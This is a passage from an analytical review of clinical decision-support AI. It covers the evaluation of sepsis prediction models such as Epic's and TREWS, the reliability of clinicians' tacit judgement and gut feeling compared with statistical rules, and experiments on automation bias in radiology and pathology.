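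The improvement over the 0.47 that Kamran and colleagues found is probably smaller than it looks. Kamran and colleagues studied hospital inpatients, while Wong and colleagues included everyone who came to the emergency department. At MetroHealth, the median visit without sepsis lasted about five hours. A model can more easily tell a septic patient from someone who soon goes home than from another very sick patient on a ward. The new model also did worst at the two systems that contributed only large referral centres, which had sicker patients and longer stays.

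It also cannot help every patient. Its scores are unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis before a usable score was available. These patients made up 30% of the septic patients at Michigan.

A more awkward problem is that the researchers counted a patient as septic only if clinicians had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If nobody recognised a patient's sepsis, a correct alert about that patient counted as false. An alert could be most valuable for these patients, but the study cannot show how many of them the model found.

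The definition could also make the model look more accurate than it was. Physicians saw the model's alerts during the study, and an alert might have led them to order the culture and antibiotics that made the patient count as septic. This effect was probably small, because the sepsis rate did not change noticeably after the new version came into use.

Sepsis-3 may also set the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians who read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model could therefore predict Sepsis-3 onset several hours ahead and still flag the patient after a good physician would have started treatment.

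### Why do the alerts still feel unreliable?

Researchers usually calculate the AUC of a sepsis score by taking each patient's highest score and checking whether the patient developed sepsis at any later point. Even a high AUC, such as 0.9, therefore measures performance over a whole hospital stay, but a physician who gets an alert needs to know whether the patient is becoming septic now.

Wong and colleagues also checked individual scores and found that staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts, depending on the health system, to find one case of sepsis that began within 12 hours. The range was 4 to 8 for sepsis at any time in the stay. The preprint *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) found a larger gap. The new version's AUC was 0.86 for patients but 0.62 for individual predictions, and its positive predictive value fell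 from 14.5% to 4%.

Wong and colleagues found that hospitals could eliminate many alerts by silencing repeats for eight hours after a patient's first, but most of the remaining alerts would still be false. The score seems better suited to choosing patients for a watchlist that a nurse can review during a quiet moment than to interrupting a physician for an immediate decision.

### Did faster responses to TREWS save lives?

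The most encouraging results for a sepsis model come from the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), developed at Johns Hopkins University. TREWS alerted clinicians only after a sign of organ dysfunction, and they then recorded whether they agreed that the patient had sepsis. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry et al., 2022) reports a sensitivity of 82%. Clinicians engaged with these alerts far more than they do with most drug alerts. They evaluated 89% of them, usually within three hours, and confirmed 38% of those they evaluated.

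Adams and colleagues, in *Nature Medicine* (2022), studied 6,877 septic patients at five hospitals whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, the patient's adjusted risk of dying in hospital was 3.3 percentage points lower, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of about 14.3% with prompt confirmation and 17.6% without it. If prompt confirmation caused the whole difference, it would save about one life for every 30 septic patients.

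But every patient in this comparison had an alert. The study compared clinicians' responses to TREWS, so it cannot show how the same patients would have done without the system. The slower group also combined different situations, since clinicians may have confirmed the alert late, never looked at it, or looked and wrongly decided that the patient did not have sepsis.

Prompt confirmation may also have been more common for patients who were easier to diagnose. Suppose that 12% of septic patients with typical symptoms die, compared with 24% of those with vague symptoms, and that the alert has no effect on anyone.

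| | Typical symptoms | Vague symptoms | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed within three hours | 80% | 20% | 14.4% |
| Not confirmed within three hours | 55% | 45% | 17.4% |

The useless alert in this example would appear to reduce mortality by 3 percentage points, almost as much as in the real study. Adams and colleagues adjusted for how patients presented and how sick they were, which should remove some of this effect. But their adjustment can use only what is in the record, and a physician may recognise an easy case from things that nobody wrote down.

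Staffing could have a similar effect. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that an alert may have gone unanswered for more than three hours because the care team was small or overwhelmed. That team's patients would probably have received slower care of every kind. Roy Adams told Freethink that the researchers had tried to control for as many factors as possible.

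Clinicians may also respond fastest to patients who look close to death, which would create the opposite bias and make prompt confirmation look less beneficial than it is. The observational data are not enough to determine which bias is larger.

Randomised evidence supports part of the explanation. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) describes a Thai trial, probably the one in which an alert shortened the median wait for antibiotics by four minutes. With the alert, 68% of septic patients received antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% without it. A machine-learning alert can therefore speed up treatment. Testing whether it can reduce deaths by anything like 18.7% would require a much larger trial, with hospitals or wards randomly assigned to have the system.

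### Why can't physicians see that a model is failing?

Hundreds of hospitals used the Epic model for about three years before the Michigan study. Sánchez attributes this kind of undetected failure to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time. A model is well calibrated if the condition occurs as often as its scores predict, for example in 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20%. A single patient with that score either has sepsis or doesn't, and neither outcome shows that the 20% was wrong.

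Even a few dozen patients may not be enough to show a physician that a score is less accurate than expected. Suppose a hospital expects 25% of its sepsis alerts to be correct, but only 12% are. A physician who receives 20 alerts should see five correct ones, and will typically see two or three. That is weak evidence of a problem, because she would see three or fewer more than one time in five even if the 25% were accurate. Across the 6,971 alerts in the Michigan study, the error would be obvious, since the hospital would expect about 1,743 correct alerts and find 843.

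The physician would also need to know which alerts were correct, but her shift may end before the culture results arrive, or the patient may move to another ward. If she gives antibiotics as a precaution and the patient improves, she may never learn whether the patient had sepsis.

Missed cases are even harder to notice. When a physician diagnoses sepsis herself, she has no particular reason to check whether the software should have warned her. Most of the patients the model missed at Michigan received antibiotics on time anyway, so its failure would not have stood out. Measuring sensitivity requires finding all the septic patients in the hospital, including those who triggered no alert.

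The timing problem can make a poor model look good. An alert that appears an hour after a physician orders cultures will often be correct, and she may remember that it matched her judgment but forget which came first. She would then rate the model's accuracy closer to its AUC of 0.87 for the whole stay than to its AUC of 0.47 before anyone acted.

Henry and colleagues interviewed 20 clinicians who used TREWS at a 285-bed hospital and found that they could come to trust it through experience and expert endorsement, without a deep understanding of machine learning. That trust may have been justified for TREWS, but physicians could have come to trust a worse model in a similar way. What physicians learn from using a model at one hospital also may not apply at another. At the thresholds in the 2026 study, a score of 30 would trigger an alert at Michigan but not at Emory.

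Epic says its customers have complete transparency. In TechTarget's *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, an Epic spokesperson says that administrators can see the full formula and its inputs, and that customers can read the accuracy measurements on a company website. A hospital can use the formula to reproduce a patient's score, but it still has to compare thousands of scores with its own patients' diagnoses to find out how often the alerts are right.

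## What is tacit clinical expertise, and what can it add to an algorithm?

A physician can notice things about a patient that never reach the software, though she may not be able to say what they were. She cannot, however, judge a sepsis score's accuracy from a handful of patients. Clinicians' hunches have predicted serious illness in several studies, but statistical rules have matched or beaten clinicians in most direct comparisons. An override that feels right is therefore trustworthy only in some situations.

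### Knowing more than we can tell

The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued in the 1950s and 1960s that we know more than we can tell, and he called the knowledge we cannot tell tacit. For example, a woman can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but she could not describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. She relies on the features without attending to each of them.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein retell the case of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who could detect life-threatening infections in babies before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not explain how they did it, so researchers took them through particular incidents in detail and identified a range of cues. Some of these had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults.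 After nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, the researchers built a course to teach the cues to new staff.

So people can sometimes put tacit knowledge into words. The nurses could describe a good deal of what they knew once somebody asked the right questions, although nobody can be sure the resulting list was complete.

### One judgement, three accounts

Imagine one of these nurses looking at a premature baby whose temperature and heart rate are normal. She feels that something is wrong.

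One explanation is that she has an illness script, which Sánchez describes as a stored pattern linking what predisposes a patient to a disease, what the disease does in the body and how it shows. Her script for infection might connect prematurity and a feeding tube with a baby who is slightly limp and greyer than yesterday. When enough of the pattern fits, she thinks of infection before she has listed the signs. Germenis (2026), in *Ontological deskilling*, adds that disease categories begin as facts a student can recite and gradually become habits of perception, which the clinician then stops noticing. He also warns that these habits can stop fitting when disease categories change, for example when a disease is split into molecular subtypes. The clinician would recognise the old category as well as before, but it would no longer guide treatment.

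Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus described how people reach this point in five stages, and Patricia Benner applied their scheme to nursing. A novice follows rules, such as calling a physician if the temperature rises above a certain point. An advanced beginner starts to recognise signs the rules don't define, such as poor colour, and a competent nurse can plan and set priorities. A proficient nurse sees at once that the baby is unwell but still has to work out what to do, while an expert usually knows what to do just as quickly. If the Dreyfuses are right, an expert no longer follows rules, so when she states the rule behind a decision, she may be inventing it.

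Gary Klein's account, recognition-primed decision making, describes what happens next. When he and his colleagues studied fire commanders, they found that the commanders usually considered only one option, though the researchers had expected them to compare two. The commanders recognised the type of fire, thought of a plausible action, and imagined carrying it out. If they foresaw a problem, they adjusted the plan, and they considered another only if they couldn't fix the first. Our nurse might think of asking for a blood culture and antibiotics, imagine the physician objecting that the vital signs are normal, and decide to ask him to come and look at the baby first.

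These accounts mostly agree, but they differ on how much of their knowledge experts could ever write down. The researchers who interviewed the neonatal nurses put more of it into words than a strict reading of the Dreyfuses would suggest. For an algorithm, missing data may be the more practical obstacle. Modern software can learn patterns from examples without anyone stating a rule, but it can't learn from a baby's limpness if nobody records it.

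### When can intuition be trusted?

Daniel Kahneman is known for documenting errors in intuitive judgement, and Klein for documenting experts' successes. They expected to disagree when they wrote their article, but they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition requires an environment regular enough to offer valid cues and an adequate chance to learn those cues through long practice with rapid and unambiguous feedback.

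Kahneman and Klein point out that a hunch based on skill and one based on a misleading shortcut feel the same to the person who has them, so a physician's confidence in a hunch does not show that it is reliable.

Spotting infection in a newborn meets both conditions fairly well. The illness changes the baby's body in ways a nurse can see before the infection becomes obvious. The nurse watches the same few babies for hours, sees many infections over the years, and usually learns within days whether she was right.

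Predicting which psychiatric patients will attempt suicide in the next year meets neither condition. An attempt may depend on a job loss or a separation that hasn't happened yet. The psychiatrist may never hear what happened to a patient after discharge, and if a patient she considered high-risk makes no attempt that year, she can't tell whether treatment helped or the risk was never high. Kahneman and Klein list suicide attempts among the outcomes that formulas predict much better than clinicians do.

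Feedback can also be plentiful but misleading. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

Clinicians can be skilled at one task and unskilled at a neighbouring one. In a review of expertise across occupations that Kahneman and Klein discuss, physicians and nurses appear on both the list of good performers and the list of poor ones. Dismissing drug alerts may well be one of the tasks that physicians learn badly. A physician who overrides an alert often doesn't find out what followed, because a pharmacist may have stopped the drug or the harm may have appeared after discharge. Years of uneventful overrides would make her confident whether or not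 she was good at judging alerts.

### How accurate is a gut feeling?

*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) tested clinicians' intuition about 3,890 children who saw a general practitioner or community paediatrician in Flanders with an acute illness. At the end of each consultation, before any test results, the clinician recorded a clinical impression of whether the illness was serious, based on the history and examination. The clinician also recorded whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, even if they were unsure why. Only 21 children later spent at least a day in hospital with a serious infection.

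| | All 3,890 children | 3,369 children whose illness seemed non-serious |
|---|---|---|
| Serious infections | 21 | 6 |
| Serious infections with a gut feeling | 13 | 2 |
| False alarms | 107 | 44 |
| Sensitivity | 61.9% | 33.3% |
| Specificity | 97.2% | 98.7% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 22.4 | 25.5 |

The positive likelihood ratio measures how strongly a warning sign should change a clinician's mind:

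positive likelihood ratio = sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity)

Multiplying the odds of illness by this ratio gives the odds when the sign is present. Before the consultation, the odds that one of these children had a serious infection were about 1 to 184. When the clinician had a gut feeling, they were 22.4 to 184, which is a probability of 10.8%.

That is close to the 12% positive predictive value of the first Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan, which looked poor. But the Epic model's likelihood ratio was only about 1.9 (33% ÷ 17%). Its predictive value reached 12% because sepsis was about 12 times as common among the Michigan inpatients as serious infection was among the Flemish children. The illnesses and patients differ too much for a fair comparison, but the Flemish clinicians' hunches were far more informative than their predictive value alone suggests.

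The right-hand column is the most relevant to what intuition adds, because the ordinary assessment of those children was reassuring. But its likelihood ratio depends on two children and would have halved if the clinician had lacked a gut feeling about one of them. The confidence interval runs from 7.9 to 82.0.

Parents' concern strongly influenced these hunches. Among children whose illness seemed non-serious, the odds of a gut feeling were 36 times as high if the parents were concerned that the illness differed from earlier ones. Convulsions, weight loss, fast breathing and a child who didn't laugh also made a gut feeling more likely, while temperature made no difference. Together, the recorded features explained only about a third of the variation, leaving much of what prompted the feeling unknown.

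Each extra year in practice lowered the odds that a clinician had a gut feeling separate from their conscious assessment by 5%, and senior clinicians' gut feelings were no more accurate than their juniors'. Van den Bruel and colleagues suggest that experienced clinicians include the same cues in their conscious assessment. In the Dreyfuses' scheme, by contrast, people move from explicit rules towards intuition as they gain skill.

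Later studies are less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* followed 8,394 children with coughs and respiratory infections in England. Clinicians with a gut feeling prescribed more antibiotics and referred more children to hospital, but after adjustment for symptoms and other factors, the feeling was not associated with whether the child came back. In *Value of parental concern and clinician's gut feeling*, a study of children with fever, the sense that a child was seriously ill had limited value, especially when a trainee reported it. The sense that the illness would pass by itself did predict that the child had no serious bacterial infection.

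That last result concerns the intuition a physician uses to dismiss an alarm. Knowing when to worry and knowing when to be reassured are separate skills, and the Flemish study mostly provides evidence for the first. Eight of the 21 seriously ill children in that study had prompted no gut feeling.

### Nurses' worry as a warning sign

In *The fifth vital sign?*, Romero-Brufau, Gaines and colleagues (2019) asked nurses on four adult wards to score their worry about each patient from 0 to 4 and to update the score if it changed. They collected scores for 31,159 patient-shifts. The likelihood ratio for transfer to intensive care within 24 hours was 17.8 for a score of 3 or 4, and 40.4 for a score of 4.

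Transfers were so rare that even when nurses were very worried, the patient usually wasn't transferred. The risk of transfer rose from 0.15% a day to 2.6% with a score of 3 or 4, and to 5.8% with a score of 4. But a patient can deteriorate and recover on the ward. Nurses identified 492 episodes of possible deterioration, and reviewers who read the charts without knowing the scores confirmed 77% of them. The share confirmed was 79% for nurses with more than a year's experience and 68% for newer nurses, which fits the idea that practice builds this skill.

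A worried nurse can also help make her prediction come true. When the score was 3, nurses called a physician or other provider in 97% of cases, and some of those calls presumably led to the transfer. Other calls could have led to prompt treatment that prevented a transfer, which would make a correct worry look wrong. The nurses could also see the vital signs, so the study measures their whole judgement and cannot isolate the tacit part.

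There is some evidence that nurses become worried before a patient's vital signs change. *Nurses' worry or concern and early recognition of deteriorating patients*, a systematic review, grouped 37 signs behind nurses' worry into ten indicators and found that nurses often described concern while vital signs were still normal. Its evidence was retrospective, so nurses who knew that a patient later collapsed may have remembered more worry than they felt at the time.

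### The case for statistical rules

In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinicians with statistical formulas and found almost none in which the clinicians were more accurate. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) covered 136 studies of medical diagnosis, psychiatric prognosis, parole, academic success and other outcomes. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the two were about equal in 64, and the clinicians were clearly more accurate in 8. The full analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), put the formulas' average advantage at about 10%.

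In most of the studies, the clinicians had all the information used in the formula, and more. More experienced clinicians did little better against the formulas than less experienced ones, and the eight studies in which clinicians outperformed the formulas had nothing obvious in common.

Clinicians' inconsistency explains much of this. In a study by Lewis Goldberg, 29 clinicians judged from personality tests whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. For each clinician, Goldberg then built a formula that imitated how they weighed the test scores. On new patients, the formula was nearly always more accurate than the clinician, because it weighed the scores the same way every time.

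Kahneman and Klein accept these findings but dispute the conclusion that clinicians are inept. Most of the comparisons involved outcomes that are hard to predict, where a formula can gain a little accuracy by applying weak cues consistently. They know of no study in this tradition in which clinicians missed a strong, valid cue that the formula used. They also expect algorithms to do better when a task is so predictable that people fail only through lapses of attention. Checking every order for a tenfold overdose is probably such a task.

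The comparisons also concern how to combine observations, not who should make them. In one early study, a scale for predicting how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy correctly identified 90% of those who went into remission, while the psychiatric staff identified 52%. The scale's 30 items were ratings, some highly subjective, that people had made from social histories and psychiatric examinations, so its success depended partly on clinicians' own impressions.

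Clinicians can contribute gut feeling in the same way. Van den Bruel and Thompson describe a rule for ruling out serious infection in children that is positive if any of four items is present: shortness of breath, a temperature above 39.5°C, diarrhoea in a child between one and two and a half years old, or the clinician's gut feeling. The rule has a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 87%. It misses far fewer sick children than gut feeling alone did in the Flemish study, but raises more false alarms.

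### The broken leg

Meehl thought some overrides were justified. Suppose a formula gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then we learn that he broke his thigh a few days ago and is in a hip cast. Anyone would ignore the formula, and nobody would have thought to include broken legs in it.

Clinicians often defend their overrides by claiming that a patient has a "broken leg", meaning a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. Grove and Meehl reply that when the clinician and the formula agree, they are right or wrong together, so any difference in accuracy must come from the cases where they disagree. If clinicians were right in more than half of those cases, they would beat the formula overall. Since they generally don't, their overrides must be wrong at least as often as right.

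True exceptions need not be rare, and clinicians may still be able to recognise them. Grove and Meehl acknowledge that many disagreements come from weighing the usual facts inconsistently, and these could hide a smaller number of good overrides. Suppose a formula is right about 800 of 1,000 patients and a physician disagrees with it about 100 of them.

| Reason for disagreeing | Patients | Physician right | Formula right |
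|---|---|---|---|
| A clear exception | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Anything else | 80 | 22 | 58 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 60 |

If she overrides the formula in all 100 cases, she is right about 780 patients, fewer than if she had always followed it. If she overrides it only for the 20 clear exceptions, she is right about 816. This is why Grove and Meehl recommend a high threshold for overriding, although they knew of no study that had tested it.

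The broken leg is a good reason to override a prediction because anyone can see the cast and everyone knows that it keeps a person at home. The override in the propranolol example is almost as well supported, because the physician had normal breathing tests and knew that the patient had taken the drug safely. A feeling that the patient "doesn't seem asthmatic" would be a much weaker reason.

People find too many "broken leg" exceptions to the formula, partly because every patient has something unusual about them and it is easy to believe that the unusual thing matters. They also remember the overrides that corrected the formula's mistakes and forget the ones that introduced new mistakes. A physician who gets no feedback on her overrides doesn't find out which ones were wrong.

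Grove and Meehl's argument doesn't carry over to most drug alerts, because it concerns formulas with a good record of predicting an outcome, whereas a drug alert typically warns of a possibility and is often irrelevant to the patient. In Brigham's intensive care units, for example, reviewers judged most overrides appropriate. The arithmetic also counts all errors equally. A physician may sensibly order a blood test for a patient who probably doesn't have sepsis, because an unnecessary test does far less harm than a missed infection. The case against overriding is therefore much stronger for a well-tested risk score than for an alert that the hospital has never checked.

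### How radiologists handled unexplained results

When a physician disagrees with image-reading AI, often her own reasons are tacit and the software gives none. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed this at a large US teaching hospital in their study *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*. Over ten months, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments form over 1,000 diagnoses. The radiologists made their own judgement before looking at the AI's result, which came without an explanation. In all three departments, the AI's result usually differed from the radiologist's judgement.

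In the chest department, the AI marked possible nodules on lung scans, and radiologists investigated where its marks differed from their own findings. They zoomed in on a mark, scrolled through the neighbouring slices, changed the contrast and looked at older scans. One radiologist checked three marks for nodules he had not identified himself, rejected one and added the other two to his report. The radiologists often changed their minds, and they felt more certain afterwards even when they overruled the AI.

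Breast radiologists had a similar tool but mostly dismissed its marks after a brief look. One said the marked tissue looked just like the normal tissue elsewhere on the image. In the third department, an AI estimated children's bone age from hand X-rays. Lebovitz and colleagues report that radiologists in these two departments either ignored the results or accepted them without much reflection.

Time probably explains part of the difference. Breast radiologists read images for more than 100 patients a day and spent under three minutes on each. The marks may also have been less useful to them. Chest radiologists worried most about overlooking a nodule, and a mark showed them where to look. For breast radiologists, the harder task was deciding whether an abnormality was cancer, and a mark without an explanation helped little with that.

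Lebovitz and colleagues did not have the patients' long-term outcomes, so nobody knows which changes and dismissals were correct, and we can't conclude that the chest radiologists used AI well and the breast radiologists used it badly. In one case, a breast radiologist was worried about an area the AI had not marked and called the patient back for more images. A colleague then judged the area benign. Following the AI might have spared the patient a second visit, but a single benign reading doesn't prove that the AI was right.

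The philosophical paper *Critical Engagement* (2025) argues that designers should let clinicians see how a model reaches its recommendations, so that they can decide whether to change their minds. The chest radiologists managed without this information because they could go back to the scan. A physician with a sepsis score has no image to zoom in on, but she can go back to the patient.

A physician may learn more from the context of a case than from an algorithm's score. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average, but contextual information that the AI did not have did. Other experiments have directly tested how physicians respond when the AI's advice is known to be wrong.

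### Judgements that do not fit a code

A physician who must enter a reason for overriding an alert may not be able to state one. The neonatal nurses had good reasons but at first could not state them. A list of reason codes based on the literature of the time would not have helped, because that literature did not include some of the cues they used. Researchers needed long interviews to find those cues, and a physician has only a few seconds to answer an alert.

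If none of the listed reasons for an override fits, the physician can pick a false one, which makes the log misleading, or give up a judgement that may be right. Nobody seems to have measured how often either happens.

There is still a good argument for asking physicians to give a reason when they override an algorithm. A reason that fits in a short phrase, such as "tolerated before", tends to be a fact that somebody else can check, like the broken leg. Having to give one could discourage the vaguer overrides that Grove and Meehl expect to be wrong. In the trials that Kwan and colleagues combined, systems that required a reason for declining advice improved care more. But the requirement would discourage sound hunches as well as mistaken ones.

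Hospitals already let staff call for help on the basis of a judgement they can't explain. Romero-Brufau and colleagues note that staff worry is the most common reason for calling a rapid response team, the specialists who come to a deteriorating patient's bedside. "Worried" in effect stands for a judgement that the nurse can't explain. Byrne, Massey and colleagues (2025) observe in *When Nurses Worry* that early warning tools often include worry even though its meaning is not always clear. Ann Van den Bruel similarly argues in a University of Oxford statement that gut feeling should count as "a valid argument for taking action", such as examining a child again or asking a more experienced colleague.

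In both examples, a hunch leads to more care. If the nurse is wrong, the team makes an unnecessary visit. A physician who dismisses a sepsis alert because the patient "looks fine" also asks others to trust a hunch, but if she is wrong, the patient may go without antibiotics for hours.

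## Can physicians tell when an algorithm is wrong?

Physicians often can't tell when an algorithm is wrong. In experiments, wrong suggestions misled even very experienced radiologists, and physicians also reject a lot of correct advice. They can still do better with an algorithm than without one, because good software is right far more often than it is wrong.

### How the two errors combine

A physician can follow wrong advice, which is automation bias, or reject right advice. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the advice is right, *r* the share of those cases that she gets right, and *w* the share she gets right when the advice is wrong. Then:

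accuracy with the algorithm = *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*) × *w*

Following wrong advice lowers *w*, and rejecting right advice lowers *r*. Suppose the advice is right 90% of the time, and a physician gets 95% of those cases right but only 30% of the cases where the advice is wrong. Her overall accuracy is 88.5%. A more sceptical colleague gets 60% of the cases with wrong advice right, but she also rejects more good advice and gets only 85% of the cases with right advice right. Her accuracy is 82.5%. If both would have scored 80% unaided, the software has raised the more trusting physician's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points and her colleague's by only 2.5.

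### Experiments with planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggested ratings were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

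Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. A wrong rating isn't necessarily a missed cancer, since it may be only one step off on the scale. Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how the radiologists would have rated the 12 images with wrong suggestions unaided. If those images were harder than the rest, the wrong suggestions explain only part of the drop.

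Experience gave more protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of nine readers looking for bulges in the brain's arteries. When the AI marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 23.3% of readings, down from 63.3% without the AI. Very experienced readers did so in 63.3% of readings with or without the AI. However, each figure comes from only 30 readings.

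In both studies, the wrong advice was on the screen for the reader to question. A physician may find it harder to notice that the software has missed something. *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer on chest X-rays, included four cancers that the researchers made the AI label as normal. The cancers were easy to see, and without AI, radiologists missed them in 2.7% of readings. With the incorrect AI result, they missed them in 20.7% to 33.0%, depending on how the researchers presented the result.

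In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested mammogram readers on real mistakes made by a commercial AI product. Ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while a camera tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms again with the AI's marks. The set included 14 cancers that the AI had missed. With the marks, the readers' median sensitivity for these cancers fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten of the 14 to five or six. Their eyes also settled on slightly fewer points per second.

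However, the readers improved with the AI on the 14 normal mammograms in the set that it had wrongly marked, which complicates the explanation. They correctly cleared 21% of these women unaided and 39% with the AI. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one of these women, whom six of the ten readers wanted to recall when they read her mammogram unaided. Only two did with the AI, although it showed three marks. The marks had suspicion scores of 10% and 35%, which readers may have found reassuringly low.

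Alternatively, the readers may have called back fewer women the second time, which would have produced both changes. The unaided reading always came first, so the study can't fully separate the effect of the AI from the effect of repetition. Still, a drop of 32 percentage points is large, and it is consistent with the chest X-ray study, which manipulated the AI's answer directly.

Training does not reliably protect physicians from an algorithm's errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six written cases. All could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o, but the researchers had put serious errors into the advice offered to half of them on three cases. That group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group with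 unaltered advice. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. It was presumably larger for physicians who read the advice, because only about 70% of participants consulted it, according to NEJM Clinician. But the comparison group had good advice, so some of the gap reflects help that the other physicians didn't get. The trial also had no untrained group, so the course may have reduced the loss considerably without eliminating it.

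Physicians may be no more likely to trust wrong advice from a machine than from a person. Sánchez cites an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI system or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases.

### What planting errors does to an estimate

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare to study in a few dozen cases. Planting errors gives a better estimate of *w*, how well physicians do when the advice is wrong, but the advice is then wrong far more often than in a clinic. The table shows radiologists' overall accuracy at different error rates, calculated from the accuracy that Dratsch and colleagues measured for right and wrong suggestions.

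| Radiologists | 30% of suggestions wrong, as in the experiment | 10% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 62% | 74% | 79% |
| Moderately experienced | 64% | 76% | 80% |
| Very experienced | 71% | 79% | 82% |

When 2% of suggestions are wrong, automation bias lowers very experienced radiologists' accuracy by less than one percentage point. In breast screening, the kind of error also matters. *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, a review of seven studies with 447,676 examinations, put the AI's false negatives at 0.02% to 0.12%, depending on the threshold, but they made up 23% of the cases in the eye-tracking study. False positives are much more common in practice, ranging from 11% to 72% in the review, so a reader who uses such a product will often dismiss its marks but get almost no practice at finding what it missed.

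The table assumes that physicians respond to rare errors as they do to common ones, and they may not. A radiologist who notices several bad suggestions in an afternoon has reason to start checking, but she has little reason to if the software has been right for the last 200 patients. If physicians do check less when errors are rare, *w* would be lower in a clinic than in the experiment.

Planted errors also tend to occur in different kinds of cases from real ones. A researcher can attach a wrong answer to an easy case, as in the chest X-ray study, and any physician it misleads would otherwise have made the correct diagnosis. Real software tends to fail on difficult cases, which the physician might have got wrong anyway. Its errors are therefore harder to spot but do less additional harm.

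### Errors that software makes on its own

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, tested a working AI with natural errors. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first unaided and then, after at least two weeks, with the AI's estimate. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test. In about 7% of the assisted estimates, an expert switched from a correct answer to an incorrect one after seeing an incorrect AI estimate. But the experts were more accurate overall with the AI.

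This 7% is not comparable with the figures from the mammography experiment because it is a share of all assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right. The rate among wrong predictions must be higher. The AI's errors, though natural, were also not rare, since it performed well on only about half the images. Some experts would probably have crossed the 25% threshold on a second attempt even without AI. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but it made the resulting estimates less accurate.

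*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which eight pathologists diagnosed 658 cases twice, with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. Accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. A pathologist who had been right without AI adopted the software's wrong answer in only 12 of the 5,264 assisted readings (0.2%).

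The harm was rare because the software was wrong in only 120 readings (2.3%). In 93 of those (77.5%), the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the software's wrong answer. The pathologist had also been wrong without the AI in 81 of the 93, so this rate is weaker evidence that the AI misled pathologists than the similar results with planted errors.

The pathologists' unaided diagnosis was correct in at most 39 of the 120 readings, and in 12 of those, or at least three in ten, they switched to the wrong answer. They were therefore not good at noticing the software's mistakes, and did well because it made so few.

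The largest trial of AI in a real screening programme points the same way. The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned 105,934 Swedish women to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that, with AI support, a single reader examined about 90% of the mammograms. Sánchez gives the results:

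| | AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

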